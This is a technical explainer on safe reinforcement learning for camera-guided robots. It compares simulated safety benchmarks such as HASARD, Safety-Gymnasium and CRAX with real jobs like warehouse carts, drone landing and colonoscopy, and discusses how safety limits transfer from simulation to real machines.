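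In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera through the colon, and the tube can injure the wall if it pushes too hard. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023) trained a policy to steer through the colon without a separate program to locate the open channel ahead. During training, constraints kept the policy as far as possible within states defined as safe.

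The researchers then checked the trained policies by formal verification, which none of the household projects above used, and selected those that satisfied all the safety constraints. Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a network obeys a rule for every input in a stated range. For example, it could prove that a policy never steers the tube right when the open channel is on the left, for any input in that range. Testing the policy on a thousand images would show only that it obeyed the rule on those images, and a limit on average cost would not guarantee that it always obeys the rule either.

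A proof that a network follows a safety rule doesn't guarantee safe movement if the camera image is misleading. If fluid on the lens makes a fold in the wall look like the open channel, the policy can follow the rule and still push the robot into the wall.

The team compared constrained and ordinary RL in a virtual colon that imitates the way tissue moves, and concluded that constraints combined with verification can improve safety. That is an early stage of evidence for medicine:

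| Test setting | What it adds | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Many attempts with no risk to anyone | Real images, friction and bleeding |
| Phantom (an artificial organ) | A real camera and real motors | The way tissue tears and heals |
| Animal tissue | Real tissue damage | Human anatomy and disease |
| Patients | Benefits and harms in actual care | Rare complications, if the trial is small |

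The colonoscopy policy reached only the first row, so its results can't support a claim of clinical safety. A hospital would need evidence from the later rows for the same policy on the same instrument.

| System | Policy uses images | RL trained it | Explicit safety limit or estimate | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | yes in simulation; partly on the real robot | yes, after imitation | yes; one budget for five risks | laboratory |
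| *SafeDojo* | yes | yes, after imitation | yes; budget for predicted contact | laboratory |
| Hu and colleagues | yes, with depth | yes | no; penalties | laboratory |
| Bahety and colleagues | yes, with depth | no; it samples and checks movements | yes; estimates for six failures | laboratory |
| *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* | yes | yes | yes; constraints and verification | simulation only |

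## Which features of simulated tasks correspond to these jobs?

Simulated safety tasks resemble real jobs mainly in what an agent has to judge from images, such as how far down a ledge is or where a moving object will be in one second. Their definitions of harm match real jobs less closely. In one task below, for example, carrying too much slows the agent, whereas an overloaded warehouse cart takes longer to stop.

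### The table of correspondences

HASARD has six tasks, all set in Doom. Tomilin and colleagues say the tasks share some elements with real work, including depth perception, memory and short-term prediction. They don't match any task to a particular job, and they say that excelling in the game would not make a policy fit for deployment. The pairings in the table are therefore an interpretation, and another engineer might choose different ones.

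The table also covers three other groups of tasks. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents camera-based tasks on a construction site and a racetrack. CRAX applies five types of constraint to simple simulated robots. MetaDrive and CARLA are driving simulators.

| Simulated feature | How the simulator computes its cost | Real counterpart | What carries over | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
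| HASARD: carrying too many weapons | Excess weight divided by capacity on picking something up, and a tenth of that at other steps | Load limit of a delivery cart | Choosing what to carry and when to return | Longer braking, tipping over |
| HASARD: choosing items in changing light | 1 per wrong item | Picking robot | Recognising items, remembering where they were | Grip, force, items piled on each other |
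| HASARD: firing rockets near bystanders | 1 per bystander killed | Cart that keeps rolling after it brakes | Predicting where others will be | Injuries, people who step aside |
| HASARD: moving platforms over lava | 1 per step on lava | Footholds of a walking robot, keep-out zones | Judging gaps, timing a jump | Slips, falls, motor limits |
| HASARD: descending a cave | 0.1 per unit fallen beyond 96 | Drone landing, robot on stairs | Judging depth | Wind, rotor wash, a person below |
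| HASARD: detonating barrels near neutral creatures | 1 per creature killed, plus 0.04 per health point lost | Household robot that could drop something fragile | Checking the surroundings before acting | Lasting harm |
| Safety-Gymnasium: operating machines on a construction site | Rises when the robot fails to avoid other robots and obstacles | Robot inspecting machines | Finding the right machine among others | Workers |
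| Safety-Gymnasium: pushing a box | Rises when the robot enters a restricted area or fails to avoid fuel drums | Cart moving goods | Steering with a blocked view | A load that could topple |
| Safety-Gymnasium: racing | Rises when the robot strays onto grass or hits roadside objects | Racing drone, car in its lane | Staying on course at speed | Rivals, traffic |
| CRAX: hazard | Fixed cost for hitting an obstacle, or a cost that grows towards the centre of a zone | Cart keeping its distance from people | Detours around danger | Hazards that move |
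| CRAX: speed | Fixed cost at each step above a limit | Speed limit for a car | Giving up reward to go slower | A limit that changes with the road or the view |
| CRAX: height | Grows with height above a limit | Robot crawling under a bar | Crouching while moving | The bar itself |
| CRAX: contact | Fixed cost for each restricted foot on the floor | Limits on which parts of a walking robot touch the ground | Controlling contacts while walking | Force |
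| CRAX: boundary | Fixed cost at each step outside an area | Box around a waste-sorting robot's trays | Working within a set area | Software that blocks the movement |
| MetaDrive and CARLA: collisions, leaving the road | Charges for each kind of event, sometimes within the reward | Self-driving car | Keeping to the road in traffic | Severity, fault, most traffic rules |

Two experiments suggest that visual perception accounts for part of these tasks' difficulty. When Tomilin and colleagues gave the learner a distance for every pixel, its reward in a harder version of the cave descent rose by 34%. When they coloured each type of object differently, its reward in the weapon-carrying task rose by 21%. Google's waste-sorting robots got similar help from coloured dots that marked misplaced objects.

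### What the Doom tasks charge for

In the weapon-carrying task, the learner collects weapons and brings them to a delivery zone, and heavier weapons earn more reward. If its capacity is 1 and it picks up a weapon that brings its load to 1.5, that step adds 0.5 to the safety cost, and every later step adds 0.05 until it delivers or drops the weapons. At 35 steps per second, ten seconds of overload would add about 18.

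The overload also halves the learner's speed. A heavy load doesn't slow a real cart by itself, but it lengthens the stopping distance, so slowing down would be a sensible response. A simulator for carts would need to reproduce the longer stopping distance, because otherwise a policy could learn to treat overloading as a waste of time instead of a danger. The game learner can also drop everything it carries at any moment, which a cart in a busy aisle can't do safely.

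The item-choosing task more closely resembles a real job. At the two harder levels, the lights go out at intervals, hiding the items. The learner can wait, walk to where it remembers seeing useful items, or look for night-vision goggles, which restore its sight but turn everything green. Tomilin and colleagues note that the tint would seem minor to a human player but significantly affects a policy that learns from images. A picking robot could face a milder version of this problem when new lamps above its station change the color of the light.

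But the learner collects an item just by walking over it. It can't crush anything or lose its grip, and it never has to pull one item out from under another. Every wrong item adds 1 to the cost, so packing the wrong shirt counts the same as breaking a bottle over the rest of an order.

In the rocket task, the learner stands still and fires at distant targets while bystanders wander nearby. Each rocket takes time to arrive, so the learner has to predict where everyone will be when it explodes. A cart that can't stop at once must also predict where people will be, but it can correct its course several times a second, which isn't possible with a rocket after launch. The task therefore better matches actions that the robot can't correct midway, such as releasing a parcel from a drone. It poorly matches harm that takes much longer to appear, such as a fire from a hob left on.

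The cost in this task counts only deaths. At the easiest level, a bystander has 60 health points, so an explosion that takes away 50 adds nothing to the cost. A robot's designers would want to penalise injuries, and probably near misses too.

In the lava task, the learner jumps between platforms to collect items. At the harder levels, the platforms change position at set intervals, and at the hardest they also move up and down. Each step on lava adds 1 to the safety cost, so 1.4 seconds there adds about 50. This is a reasonable model of a keep-out zone where a brief intrusion is a minor fault, such as a cart cutting across the corner of an empty walkway.

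A lava task that lets the agent touch lava, take a small penalty and keep walking is a poor model of a foothold. Solo-12, the small robot that jumped gaps in *SoloParkour*, could not land in a gap and walk on. The hard version of the task fits better because any contact with lava ends the episode. A designer who uses the task to study legged robots should therefore choose the hard version, even though it is much more difficult to learn.

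The barrel task raises the question of how to compare different harms. The learner shoots explosive barrels while neutral creatures roam around them, and one explosion can set off others. The cost at each step is

c = n + 0.04 × L

- n is the number of neutral creatures killed.
- L is the number of health points the learner loses.

The learner starts with 100 health points, so its own death adds 4 to the cost, as much as killing four creatures. A learner that killed three creatures to save itself would therefore have a lower cost than one that died to spare them. For a robot among people, a designer would need to give harm to others a much larger weight or a separate budget.

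Killed creatures also reappear elsewhere on the map, whereas a glass dropped in a home stays broken. This is why *SafeMimic* estimates the risk of a movement before the robot tries it. At the hardest level of the barrel task, the learner could take a similar precaution by pushing a barrel away from the creatures before shooting it. None of the algorithms that Tomilin and colleagues tested learned to do this, probably because pushing a barrel earns no immediate reward.

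### From a fall in Doom to a drone landing

The cave task rewards the learner for getting to the bottom and charges it for health lost in falls. It earns 0.05 for each unit of depth, and a fall costs

c = 0.1 × (d − 96) if d is more than 96, and 0 otherwise,

where d is the distance fallen in the game's units. At the easiest level, each step of the staircase is 24 units high, so the learner can drop four steps at a time without any cost. The way it divides up the descent makes a large difference:

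| Way of descending 960 units | Cost of each fall | Total cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 falls of 24 units | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| 10 falls of 96 units | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| 5 falls of 192 units | 9.6 | 48 | 48 |
| 1 fall of 960 units | 86.4 | 86.4 | 48 |

All four ways earn the same reward, but long falls save time. A learner without a safety limit jumped. At the easiest level, its average reward was 243, equivalent to a descent of about 4,870 units. Its average cost was 476, almost exactly the cost of one fall of that length.

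A drone's landing limit would apply to its speed at touchdown, not to the height it came down from. In free fall, one determines the other, because an object dropped from height d lands at a speed v with

v² = 2 × g × d

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If v₀ is the speed after a fall of 96 units, and if falls in the game follow this rule, the cost above that speed becomes

c = 9.6 × (v² / v₀² − 1)

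The game's formula is equivalent to a limit on impact energy, which also grows with the square of speed, so it is a sensible way to penalise a hard landing. For example, landing at twice the permitted speed receives a penalty of 28.8, the same as a fall of 384 units.

The two formulas are no longer equivalent once the drone uses its motors. A drone that descends 100 metres at 0.4 metres per second lands gently, but a formula based on height would penalize it for the full 100 metres. The designer has to put the measured touchdown speed into the second formula instead.

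Even then, the formula is incomplete. The next table uses a hypothetical limit of 0.5 metres per second, which is about the speed of an object dropped from 1.3 centimetres:

| Landing | Downward speed (m/s) | Sideways speed (m/s) | Person below | Cost | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 0.4 | 0 | no | 0 | yes |
| Too fast | 1.0 | 0 | no | 28.8 | no |
| In a gust | 0.4 | 1.5 | no | 0 | no, the drone may tip over |
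| Onto someone | 0.4 | 0 | yes | 0 | no |

The formula detects only one of the three bad landings. It has no term for sideways movement, so it doesn't measure the most obvious effect of wind. It also doesn't account for anyone on the ground, and the cave contains no creatures that the learner could land on. If a drone landed on someone at 0.4 metres per second with its propellers spinning, the formula would record no violation.

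A drone that descends straight into its own rotor wash, the air that its propellers push downwards, can lose lift. Near the ground, the wash can also blow dust in front of the camera. In the simulated cave, the learner's actions have neither effect. Adding them would require changing the simulator's physics rather than the cost formula.

The total cost also does not show how the damage is spread across falls. Ten falls of 106 units have a total cost of 10, the same as one fall of 196 units. A drone's landing gear may only wear down after ten slightly hard landings but may break in one much harder landing.

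An engineer could therefore set separate costs for downward speed, sideways speed and time spent low above a person. The budget for time low above a person would be close to zero, while the budget for downward speed could allow an occasional bump.

Limiting the height of a fall is also the wrong safety constraint for stairs. A humanoid that misses a single 15-centimetre step can topple over, but a one-step fall in the cave carries no penalty because the learner never loses its balance.

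### Construction sites, boxes and racetracks

The Safety-Gymnasium tasks take place in more familiar surroundings, such as a construction site where a robot operates machines, docks at set positions or pushes a box to a destination. Higher levels add other robots, exhaust fans, restricted areas and fuel drums. These tasks resemble the jobs of an inspection robot that visits a list of machines and a cart that moves boxes.

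Ji and colleagues describe several basic objects that trigger costs, some of which have clear real counterparts. A "vase" is a fragile object that triggers a cost when the robot touches or displaces it, similar to the rule in *SafeVLA* against disturbing items in a tight cluster. A "hazard" is an area, like a marked walkway, that the robot can enter but that triggers a cost. A "gremlin" is a moving object, so the robot has to track it.

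The similarity is weaker for movement. Tomilin and colleagues, who compare the suite with their own, point out that the few moving objects on the construction site follow fixed paths and that none of the tasks involves vertical movement. A policy could pass such a test by learning the paths, which would not help it on a site where forklifts change routes as the work changes.

In the racing task, the robot must reach a goal without straying onto the grass or hitting roadside objects. This resembles keeping a car in its lane, and the policy must recognise the edge of the track from its images. A racing drone must also stay on course, but it can hit the ground or a gate above it, and *MonoRace* showed that it can also fly into its rivals.

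The suite also has a task in which two robot hands throw and catch a ball. One finger joint can bend 20 degrees either way, but the task adds a cost of 1 at every step when that joint is more than 10 degrees from its middle position. Limits on a walking robot's joints work in much the same way. Because the finger's limit is well inside its mechanical range, the hand can exceed the limit in training without necessarily breaking the finger.

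### Five types of limit in CRAX

CRAX is useful for comparing the mathematical form of different limits. In simplified form, Tomilin and colleagues compute the cost at each step as follows:

- **Hazard zone:** k × max(0, 1 − distance / radius), where the distance is from the robot to the centre of the zone.
- **Speed:** w if the robot's speed is above the limit, otherwise 0.
- **Height:** w × max(0, h − h_max) / δ, where h is the robot's height, h_max is the limit and δ sets how steeply the cost rises.
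- **Contact:** β for each restricted foot that touches the floor.
- **Boundary:** b if the robot is outside the permitted area, otherwise 0.

The constants k, w, β and b set the size of each cost. Contact with a solid obstacle incurs a fixed cost instead of one calculated with the hazard-zone formula.

The robot can obey limits on speed, height and contact without knowing anything about its surroundings. For example, it can stay below a fixed speed using only its joint sensors. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of vision-based safety, even if the policy receives images. The hazard and boundary tasks are more relevant because safety in them depends on where the robot is relative to other things.

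Real speed limits require vision. The warehouse cart's limit, for example, depended on what its camera could see, such as at a blind corner. In CRAX, a simulated humanoid's limit is instead 1.41, 1.06 or 0.71 metres per second, depending on the level, and is based on how fast the robot moves when unrestricted. To reproduce the cart's limit, a designer could recalculate it at each step from the distance to the nearest space the camera can't see.

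The height task is also an imperfect match. It imitates a low ceiling but limits the height of the robot's centre of mass to between 1 and 1.3 metres, so a humanoid could satisfy the limit with its head above the ceiling. In the study by Mestres and colleagues, where a real humanoid learned to crawl, the height limit covered the head as well as the body.

In CRAX's pushing task, the robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard, but not when the block it pushes enters one. A policy could learn to avoid hazards itself while pushing the block through them. If a warehouse cart pushed a pallet that way, the pallet could hit someone's legs and the recorded cost would still be zero. A designer can fix this by applying the same cost to the load as to the robot.

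In the walking task, a robot crosses a path with hazard zones, and the penalty grows with the square of how far its foot goes into a zone. A foot halfway to the centre receives a quarter of the penalty it would receive at the centre. This suits a puddle, where a deeper step is worse, but on stairs even a small overlap with the edge may be dangerous because the foot can slip. The task partly allows for this by adding a separate penalty when the robot falls.

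### Collisions and lane limits in driving simulators

MetaDrive and CARLA are closer to their real counterpart than Doom is to any of the jobs here, since both simulate cars on roads. A simple formula for the kind of cost used in *SafeDreamer*'s MetaDrive tests is

c = (1 for a collision) + (1 for leaving the road)

Each term is zero if the event doesn't happen. The formula is easy to apply, but it gives the same penalty for a scrape at 5 km/h as for a crash at 50 km/h, which involves 100 times as much energy. It also gives no penalty for running a red light if no one is crossing.

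Designers who count collisions also need a rule about fault. In the Waymo study, for example, some failures happened because another vehicle ran into the car. Penalizing the policy for those may teach it to drive oddly to avoid rear-end collisions, but excluding all collisions from behind may teach it that sudden braking carries no penalty.

Tomilin and colleagues cite CARLA projects that subtract a penalty from the reward when the car collides or changes lanes too often. In the racing simulator TORCS, other researchers have penalised leaving the track and deviating from the intended speed. Without a budget, these policies would fail the third of the four tests for a full case. This is due to how the researchers set up the training, since the same events can be recorded as a separate cost.

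### What the simulators seldom include

A warehouse cart has to respect several limits at once, including those on its speed, its load, its distance from people and the area it may enter. Each HASARD or CRAX task has a single budget, even where the cost combines different events. Tomilin and colleagues suggest separating harm to the learner from harm to others in the barrel task, and adding a jump limit in the lava task. Separate budgets would show whether a method can satisfy one limit without using up the allowance for another.

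The creatures in the barrel task don't react to the learner as people might. Each one walks towards one of seven fixed points and gets a new destination every five seconds, regardless of where the learner is. A policy trained among them could learn to pass close behind them, which is safe only if they keep walking. A warehouse worker might stop, turn back to pick something up, or step aside in the same direction as the cart. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully covered the safety constraints that arise when people and machines work together.

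HASARD also ensures that the learner can always avoid a cost. For example, when the lava platforms move, the learner is briefly immune to harm. Real robots have no such guarantee, for example when a cart reaches a blind corner.

**Sensor faults.** The item task turns off the lights and the cave gets darker towards the bottom, but the camera keeps working. Real cameras can fail in less obvious ways, as with the electrical interference on a *MonoRace* drone or the delayed images in *When World Models Lie*. HASARD also displays the agent's health at the bottom of the picture, so the policy's input immediately shows any damage from a step. A robot's camera image doesn't show how close the robot came to injuring someone.

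**Rare events.** Simulated hazards are common so that the learner meets them often enough to learn from them. The easiest level of the item task, for example, starts with 40 harmful items and 30 small health items. In a warehouse, the most dangerous situation may arise once in thousands of trips. If a policy causes a serious accident in one episode out of 1,000, a test of 128 episodes, the number used in CRAX, has an 88% chance of containing no such accident. Even if that accident had a cost of 10, it would add only 0.01 to the average cost per episode, compared with CRAX's budget of 25.

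Designers can make rare events more common in training, as *SafeVLA* does by filling its simulated homes with risky situations. The policy then gets more practice at avoiding them, but its average cost in the simulator no longer estimates how often accidents will happen in use. To get that estimate, designers would need to know how often each situation arises in the real job and weight the results accordingly.

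## Do policies that keep within limits in simulation do so on a real machine?

Some do, but a good safety score in simulation doesn't guarantee it. Policies that work from camera images often struggle to stay within their limits even in simulation, and one that does may still be far too dangerous for a real job. The real machine also differs from its simulated copy in how things look, how it moves and how violations can be detected. Researchers have found ways to make policies less sensitive to these differences, but much of the testing only moves a policy from one simulation to another.

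### Scores from camera images

In one HASARD task, the learner collects health items and has to leave harmful ones alone. These are average results per 60-second episode at the easiest level, with a budget of about 5 harmful items:

| Player | Reward | Harmful items collected |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a safety limit | 50.8 | 52.4 |
| PPO with the plain Lagrangian update | 36.4 | 5.3 |
| PPO with PID control of the weight | 38.2 | 4.9 |
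| A human | 51.0 | 5.7 |

PID control avoided nine tenths of the harmful items and lost a quarter of the reward. But the human earned as much as the learner without a limit and made about as few mistakes as the learners with one. This suggests that the learners lost reward more because they lacked skill than because speed and safety unavoidably conflict.

At the hardest level, the human earned 36.9 and the PID-controlled learner 13.5, both with about 5 harmful items or fewer. The human results come from only ten episodes per task, but Tomilin and colleagues plausibly explain the gap by noting that the human often won with strategies no algorithm learned, such as finding the night-vision goggles before collecting anything else. The best algorithm matched the human only in the rocket task.

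Part of the gap came from starting with tasks that were too difficult. When the researchers divided 300 million training steps equally among the three levels, the PID-controlled learner earned a reward of 18.8 at the hardest level, compared with 6.7 when it trained only at that level. Its cost rose from 3.9 to 4.9, so the policy trained only at the hardest level had been more cautious than its cost limit required.

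Hard limits made the plain Lagrangian learner so cautious that it earned almost no reward in five of six tasks. A policy can pass a simulated safety test by keeping the robot still, but a real cart that stayed still in an aisle would block it.

The results also depend on choices that have little to do with the safety method. In the cave task, the average cost under PID control was 44 with PPO but 299 with TRPO, an older RL algorithm. The second figure contradicts the paper's statement that the TRPO versions met the safety threshold. Most experiments allowed only a small set of actions, with up to 54 combinations in the cave. With the game's full controls, which have 864 combinations and continuous aiming, the plain Lagrangian learner's reward in the cave fell from 147 to 41.

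Colour-coded objects and distance readings improved rewards by 21% and 34% in the two tasks described earlier. Both aids came directly from the game, so the labels and distances were exact. A real vision network or depth camera would make errors and would probably help less. The distance experiment used PPO without a safety limit, so it doesn't show that depth makes a policy safer.

In CRAX, no method learned anything useful from images on five of the eight tasks. Even PPO without a safety limit failed on those five, so the limit wasn't the main obstacle. On the other three, results varied more between training runs when the policies used images. A camera that watched the robot from outside gave worse results than one mounted on it.

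With numerical readings instead of images, the Lagrangian method met the budget in seven of eight tasks at the easiest level and in all eight at both harder levels, although it earned little reward. A fixed penalty met the budget in seven tasks at the easiest level, three at the next and two at the hardest, so a penalty that works in an easy setting can't be relied on to work in a harder one.

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how much chance affects comparisons between methods. The margin of error was about 40% of the average score with three training runs per method, and 22% with five. The tests of Safe SLAC used three runs per task, so small differences between its results and those of other methods may be due to chance.

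### What a budget allows in an hour

To compare a simulated budget with a real job, an engineer can convert it into a rate:

violations per hour = cost per episode × 3,600 / T

T is the length of an episode in seconds. This works when each violation adds 1 to the cost. In HASARD, a full episode lasts 60 seconds, so the hourly rate is 60 times the cost of an episode:

| At the easiest level, per hour | PPO without a limit | PPO with PID control |
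|---|---|---|
| Harmful items collected | 3,146 | 294 |
| Bystanders killed | 2,464 | 302 |
| Time spent on lava | 4 min 56 s | 1 min 27 s |

PID control cut simulated bystander deaths by 88%, which the benchmark counts as meeting the limit. But the learner still killed about 300 bystanders an hour in a scene with only four at a time. "Within budget" means that a policy met a limit someone chose, and this limit would be absurd for any machine near people.

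The item task has a similar problem. Useful items are worth between 1 and 6 points, so the PID-controlled learner collected at most 38 of them along with its 4.9 harmful ones. At least 11% of the items it picked up were therefore harmful, which is too many for a warehouse that expects 99.9% of picks to succeed.

Tomilin and colleagues chose the budgets to make the tasks difficult while leaving some margin for error, not to meet the requirements of a particular job. A designer who wants a budget for a job has to start from the accident rate the job allows. If a warehouse accepts one contact with a person per 2,000 hours of driving, about a year of single shifts, the budget is one contact per 120,000 one-minute episodes, or about 0.000008 per episode.

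To show with 95% confidence that a policy meets this limit, a tester would need about 360,000 episodes without contact. At HASARD's speed of about 50,000 steps per second, that would take a little over four hours, compared with 6,000 hours on a real cart. Testers can therefore use simulation to check limits that would be impractical to check on a warehouse floor, but the result is only useful if the simulated episodes resemble the real ones.

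### Why training leaves no margin

Training for reward pushes a policy towards its cost limit, because staying below the limit would mean giving up reward. In the three HASARD tasks with a budget of about 5, the PID-controlled learner's costs were 4.9, 5.0 and 5.3.

A small error in the simulator can then cause many violations. Suppose the warehouse cart learns in a simulator where it reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. At 1.5 metres per second, it needs 1.43 metres to stop. If a person is standing in the aisle, the fastest way to keep the one-metre gap is to start reacting 2.43 metres away, and training will tend to produce exactly that behaviour.

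On the real floor, the delay is 0.3 seconds and the braking rate is 0.8 metres per second squared. The cart now needs 1.86 metres to stop, which leaves it 57 centimetres from the person. It never breached the limit in simulation, but it now does so every time it meets somebody, even though the simulated delay and braking rate were both close to the real values.

Designers can build in a safety margin by training with a tighter budget than they need. When Tomilin and colleagues set budgets of 15, 25 and 35 in CRAX, the Lagrangian method adapted to each. However, tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it. How large the margin should be depends on how the real machine and its surroundings differ from the simulation.

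### Four gaps between simulation and reality

The problem is an old one in safe RL. Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, already asked how a vision-based agent that had learned to avoid obstacles in a low-stakes environment could move to a more complex, high-stakes one and still satisfy its safety constraints. For the warehouse cart, the differences fall into four groups:

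| Gap | In the simulator | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Clean images, a limited set of textures and lights | Glare, a dirty lens, new packaging, motion blur |
| Physics and delay | Known weight, grip and motor response | Changing loads, worn tyres, a slow computer |
| Missing situations | Only what the designers included | Someone lying on the floor, a sheet of glass |
| Cost signal | An exact count of breaches | A sensor that misses some and invents others |

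Images contain far more detail than a policy needs, and some of that detail may happen to correlate with safety in simulation. If every simulated worker wears an orange vest, a robot cart can stay within its safety limit by slowing down for anything orange. It may then fail to slow down for a real visitor in a grey coat.

Lesy, Troch and colleagues address this with a method called Safety-Aware Invariant Representations (SAIR). It trains the encoder to give similar latent states to images that call for the same behaviour, however different they look. The idea behind it is bisimulation, which treats two situations as equivalent if the same actions have the same results in both. A simplified measure of the difference between situations i and j, for a given action, is

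D(i, j) = |rᵢ − rⱼ| + |cᵢ − cⱼ| + γ × D(i′, j′)

- r and c are the reward and cost that the action brings in each situation.
- i′ and j′ are the situations that follow.
- γ is the discount factor.

The difference between two pictures of an empty aisle is zero even if the posters on the wall differ. If a worker is standing close to the cart's path in one picture, the reward for driving on may be the same in both, but the safety cost is different. A measure based on reward alone could treat these two pictures as the same and discard the information about the worker as well as the posters.

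Lesy and colleagues built the Distracting Safety Gymnasium to test the method. It adds visual distractions to simulated safety tasks. Users can change the colours of the goal, the hazards and the fragile vases, once per episode or at every step. They can replace the background with photographs or video.

SAIR did better than existing safe RL methods when the distractions changed during an episode. This is evidence that an encoder can learn to ignore irrelevant changes without losing the information it needs for safety. The result doesn't cover the whole appearance gap, because glare on a real lens can hide a hazard that a new background would leave in view. Lesy and colleagues have released the benchmark and SAIR's trained networks, but not the algorithm's source code, so other researchers can check the scores more easily than they can apply the method to their own robots.

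Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how far changes in physics alone can push a policy over its limit. They trained a small simulated robot to move around without hitting hazards, then tested it under 64 combinations of mass and friction, using eight values of each that ranged from half to one and a half times the original.

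Some of the robots trained with random noise mixed into their actions. With a noise weight of 0.29, for example, the robot's movement was 71% the policy's choice and 29% random. Because the noise can push a robot off course, this training encourages it to stay further from hazards, and the extra distance also protects it if its mass or grip changes.

| Task | Safety limit | No noise: average cost | No noise: worst cost | Noise of 0.29: average cost | Noise of 0.29: worst cost |
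|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed hazard | 5 | 317 | 805 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 269 | 863 | 18 | 96 |
| Eight hazards and eight vases | 25 | 89 | 537 | 168 | 859 |

In the easiest task, the robot trained without noise committed hundreds of violations, while the one trained with noise committed almost none. In the middle task, noise reduced the cost by more than 90% on average, but the cost was still over the limit. In the most crowded task, the robot trained with this much noise did worse than the one trained without it. Zubia and colleagues warn that they can't establish which amount of noise is best, because these figures come from a single batch of policies.

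These robots also had an easier task than a cart with a camera, because their simulated lidar beams passed through objects and nothing could block their view of hazards. The test therefore isolates the effect of physics, and a real camera would also introduce the appearance gap.

Zubia and colleagues then used the trained policy as a guide for a second policy learning a new task under different physics. The new policy controls the robot until the first unsafe event, after which the guide takes over. When the robot was 50% heavier and had half the friction, a guide trained with noise made learning almost completely safe from the start. On a real machine, however, the first unsafe event could itself be a collision.

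A simulator can wait for the network to finish its calculations before moving anything, so delay is easy to overlook. In a warehouse, the cart and the people keep moving while the network computes. HASARD's comparison with a human partly hides this problem, because the human played in real time and needed time to react, while the learner could choose a precise action without that delay. A fair test of a policy for a real cart would include the cart's processing time.

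**Missing situations.** A simulator can generate unlimited variations, but only of situations its designers thought to include. Suppose the cart breaches its limit on 1 in 1,000 simulated trips. In the real warehouse, 2% of trips pass a pallet wrapped in reflective film, which the simulator doesn't include, and the cart breaches its limit on one fifth of those. The overall rate is then about 5 in 1,000, five times the simulated rate. Running more simulated trips would make the original estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate, because none of them would include the film.

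This gap can also involve a quantity that nobody simulated, such as the battery current in *SoloParkour*.

A simulator counts breaches exactly, but a real cart needs a detector, and even a good one can miscount. At ten images per second, an eight-hour shift produces 288,000 images. If the detector wrongly reports a breach in 1 of every 10,000 images, it will report about 29 false breaches, more than the cart's limit of 20.

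Missed breaches are more dangerous. If the detector misses 30% of them, a cart with 20 recorded breaches has committed about 29. If the cart continues to learn from this count, it can also learn where breaches go unrecorded, such as in the detector's blind spots. The count would then fall without people being any safer.

Costs are also rare, which typically makes safety constraints harder to estimate than rewards, according to *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The cart is rewarded for deliveries dozens of times per shift, but if it is nearly safe, it experiences very few breaches to learn from. The paper proposes training the encoder with a safety measure that is easier to learn than the raw cost, and reports good results in tasks with numerical readings and with images.

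### Domain randomisation

The most common way to prepare a policy for a real machine is domain randomisation, or training it in many versions of the simulator. For the cart, each version could have a different load, tyre grip, delay, lighting and camera position. The designers hope the policy will then handle the real warehouse as if it were another of these versions. Several of the walking robots described earlier were trained this way, with simulated flaws in their depth images.

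For safe RL, the usual formulation limits the cost averaged over all the versions:

maximise over π:  E[ reward of π in version ξ ]

subject to:  E[ cost of π in version ξ ] ≤ d

ξ is the list of settings that defines a version, such as the weight of the load and the grip of the floor, and E is the average over all versions. As with the average over shifts, a policy can meet this limit and still be unsafe in a particular place:

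| Simulated floor | Share of training | Breaches per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 60% | 5 |
| Dusty | 30% | 20 |
| Wet | 10% | 110 |

The average is exactly 20 breaches, so the cart meets its budget. In a cold store with a permanently wet floor, it would commit 110 breaches per shift. The simulator included that floor and recorded the danger, but the danger doesn't show in the average.

The designers also have to choose the range of each setting. If the range is too narrow, it may not include the conditions in the real warehouse. A range that is too wide forces the cart to drive as if the floor could always be icy, so it makes fewer deliveries.

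*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add caution where it is most needed. It starts from a bound on the real cost, which in simplified form is

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL / (1 − γ) × M

- M is the average mismatch between the next state in simulation and in reality, over the situations the policy gets into.
- L measures how strongly the real long-run cost depends on the state.
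- γ is the discount factor.

With γ at 0.99, the mismatch is multiplied by 99L, because an error in one step carries over into all later steps. A simulator that looks accurate at each step can therefore still badly underestimate the cost of a whole episode.

Nobody can measure M before running the real machine, so the method estimates it from disagreement between versions of the simulator:

1. At each step, several versions with different physics start from the same state and carry out the same action.
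2. The algorithm calculates how much their predictions of the next state vary.
3. It multiplies this variance by a constant, λ, and adds the result to the cost.
4. An ordinary safe RL method then trains the policy under the original budget, using the higher cost.

Suppose three versions of the cart brake at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 metres per second squared. After half a second of braking at full strength, their speeds differ by up to 0.3 metres per second. After half a second at one fifth of full strength, they differ by up to 0.06, and the variance is 25 times smaller. Gentle braking takes five times as long, but its total penalty is a fifth as large. The cart therefore learns to slow down early and gently, because uncertainty about its brakes in the simulator then matters less.

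On two real robot platforms, policies trained with this method kept within their limits without retraining and performed at least as well as policies trained with standard domain randomisation, which often exceeded the limits. This is direct evidence that a policy's safety in simulation can carry over to a real machine, but that it can fail to when designers only randomise the simulation and average over the variations.

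The method's proof holds only if the mismatch is bounded, λ is large enough, and some policy can meet the budget after the penalty. The disagreement between versions of the simulator is also only a substitute for the real mismatch. If every version leaves out the same delay, their predictions will agree and the penalty will be zero, even though they are all wrong. The theory by As and colleagues also assumes that the policy receives the machine's state, so it doesn't guarantee anything for a cart that must infer its state from a camera.

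### Which policies transfer without retraining

Policies can transfer to real machines despite the gaps. A drone trained in simulation flew through a real forest, and the robots in *Agile But Safe* and *SoloParkour* ran and climbed with policies that had never trained on real hardware. As and colleagues take such successes as a sign that modern simulators reproduce many robots' physics well.

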